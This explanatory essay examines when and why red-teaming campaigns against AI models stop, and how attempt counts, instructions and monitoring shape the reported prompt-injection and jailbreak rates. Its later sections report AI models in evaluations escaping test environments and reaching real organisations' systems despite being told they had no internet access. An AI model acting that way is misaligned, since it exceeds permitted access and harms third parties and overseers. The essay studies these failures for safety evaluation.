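Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited through professional and social networks, then through the participants' own contacts. The group included company testers and engineers, university researchers and staff of outside testing firms. Two early interviews helped to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers then sorted the answers into recurring themes.

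Eleven participants said red teaming takes place after developers have built the software, and four said it takes place just before public release. A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rework and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason to end the testing. One participant's red team tested weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors linked to it. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness, and the company's leaders ordered the red team to stop its attacks. Another participant recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

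In both stories, success led to pressure to stop. If leaders halt every campaign after its second serious finding, each report will list two serious weaknesses, whether the target has two or twenty. The time it took to find them would be more informative, if reported.

Other campaigns end when the testers finish a list. One participant worked from four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. Testers know the size of such a campaign from the start, but they don't look for harms that the list omits.

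These are the recollections of a small group, more than half of whom had been red teaming for less than a year. They show some of the reasons campaigns end, but not how common each reason is.

### How instructions change the findings

Public records cover more campaigns but in less detail. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some campaigns had a fixed number of queries, while others ran until they met a convergence criterion, usually that the results had stopped changing much.

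The instructions varied just as widely. Some testers were told only to make the system behave badly, while others received a list of defined harms. To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open models, using the same method and judge throughout. The table shows the success rates for the 20,812 usable results.

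| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Both features came with the original instructions, and the published averages imply that two of the five originals had examples and two had definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two sets of instructions and the other three, which may differ in many ways. Adding sets of instructions, rather than attacks, would solve this problem.

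The researchers did control how specifically the instructions named the harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm". The rate fell to 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life, and was 5.3% when they also mentioned making the poison ricin. Feffer and colleagues explain that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. Another possible reason is that a broad instruction lets the attacker choose milder requests. Either way, a reader would need the instructions to interpret the reported rate.

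### Finding nothing, and trying again

Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk isn't necessarily low just because a red team failed to find it, since bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources. They also say that the number of attack rounds can significantly change the outcome, as can the team's make-up, its instructions and the target's access to tools.

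Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded more often when the attacker had more attempts. The tests used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan recorded a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A campaign that stopped after one attempt per scenario would have reported less than a thirteenth of the rate at 100 attempts.

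Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, not 63%.

Bengio and colleagues use developers' own figures to plot how often prompt injection succeeds within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over that period but remained relatively high.

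### What the published figures leave open

Developers often publish test results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the rate for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

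In another set of tests, attackers tried to hijack Opus 5 while it used a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But attackers choose their own scenarios, and the Gray Swan benchmark did record successful attacks on the same model.

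VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with extra safeguards. Professional red-teamers also tested that model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each, according to VentureBeat. The total alone doesn't show how many hours went into any one risk. The later GPT-5.2 card includes scores for prompt injection but doesn't show how success rates change over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 reports improvements over earlier models instead of absolute rates, so a reader can't tell whether a rate fell from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

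The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often reports how long its experts needed to succeed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

The table covers these campaigns and a set of Anthropic evaluations that stopped unexpectedly in July 2026. A dash means that a detail is missing here but may be in the full documents.

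| Campaign | Size | Set beforehand? | Reason for ending | Adaptive tests? | Results by number of attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 and rivals | Up to 15 attempts | Apparently | — | — | Yes |
| Browser tests, Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | — | — | — | — |
| Coding tests, Opus 4.8 | — | — | — | Yes | One attempt |
| Outside testing, GPT-5 | Over 5,000 hours | — | — | — | — |
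| Prompt-injection tests, GPT-5.2 | — | — | — | — | No |
| AI Security Institute, ChatGPT | About six hours | — | Apparently success | — | Time to success |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | 141,006 past runs reviewed | — | Signs of unintended internet access | — | — |

### Time to a successful attack

When a campaign ends with a successful attack, the time it took is a measure of how well the target resists. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get certain kinds of harmful request past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

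A single search gives only a rough estimate of the average time to success. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour. If one search succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 1.6 to about 240 hours. With one search per model, the times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. So even if the institute's figure came from one search per model, it would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

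The time also depends on what the testers are trying to obtain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A one-hour campaign would probably find nothing in the first area and several failures in the second. The speaker adds that a model can therefore look very robust in its system card, yet users may post toxic responses from it soon after release.

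### The halt of July 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, after finding records of runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In these evaluations, a model had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began the same day. It followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

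The review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing partner had left a connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. Before the halt, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records after the evaluations finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A campaign can therefore run many more tests than anyone examines closely.

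By 31 August, the internal evaluations and those by outside partners were running again. Anthropic's two posts do not give the date testing resumed or the number of evaluations the halt interrupted.

Whether the halt counts as an outside event depends on what the tests were measuring. It applied to every cyber evaluation at once, regardless of how well the model was doing, so it probably had little connection with the scores in any one of them. But a tester estimating how often models attack real systems would need an anytime-valid method, because the results themselves caused the halt.

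The new rules also make it harder to combine results from before and after the halt. By default, cyber evaluations now run without internet access. The instructions must state which targets and actions are allowed, and an automatic monitor should end any run that goes beyond them. Testers should record a run that the monitor ends as a separate outcome, not as an ordinary unfinished run, because the model's behaviour caused the interruption.

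### Nobody has rerun these campaigns for longer

The best way to test whether a campaign stopped too early would be to continue it with the same testers and the same version of the target, and see what else they find. Nobody seems to have done this and published the results for any campaign in the table. Tests by another team are not a substitute, because a new failure may come from different methods rather than from the extra time.

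Real use sometimes reveals failures that testing missed, but only if someone notices them. In a later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same kind of behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

The published campaigns are also a selected group. Feffer and colleagues could review only public reports, and some of those mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Ren and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons not to disclose results that could damage their reputation. Their interviewees reported that leaders sometimes interfered while testing was still under way. A campaign that managers stopped in anger may never produce a public report, so published records could make such endings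 look rarer than they are.
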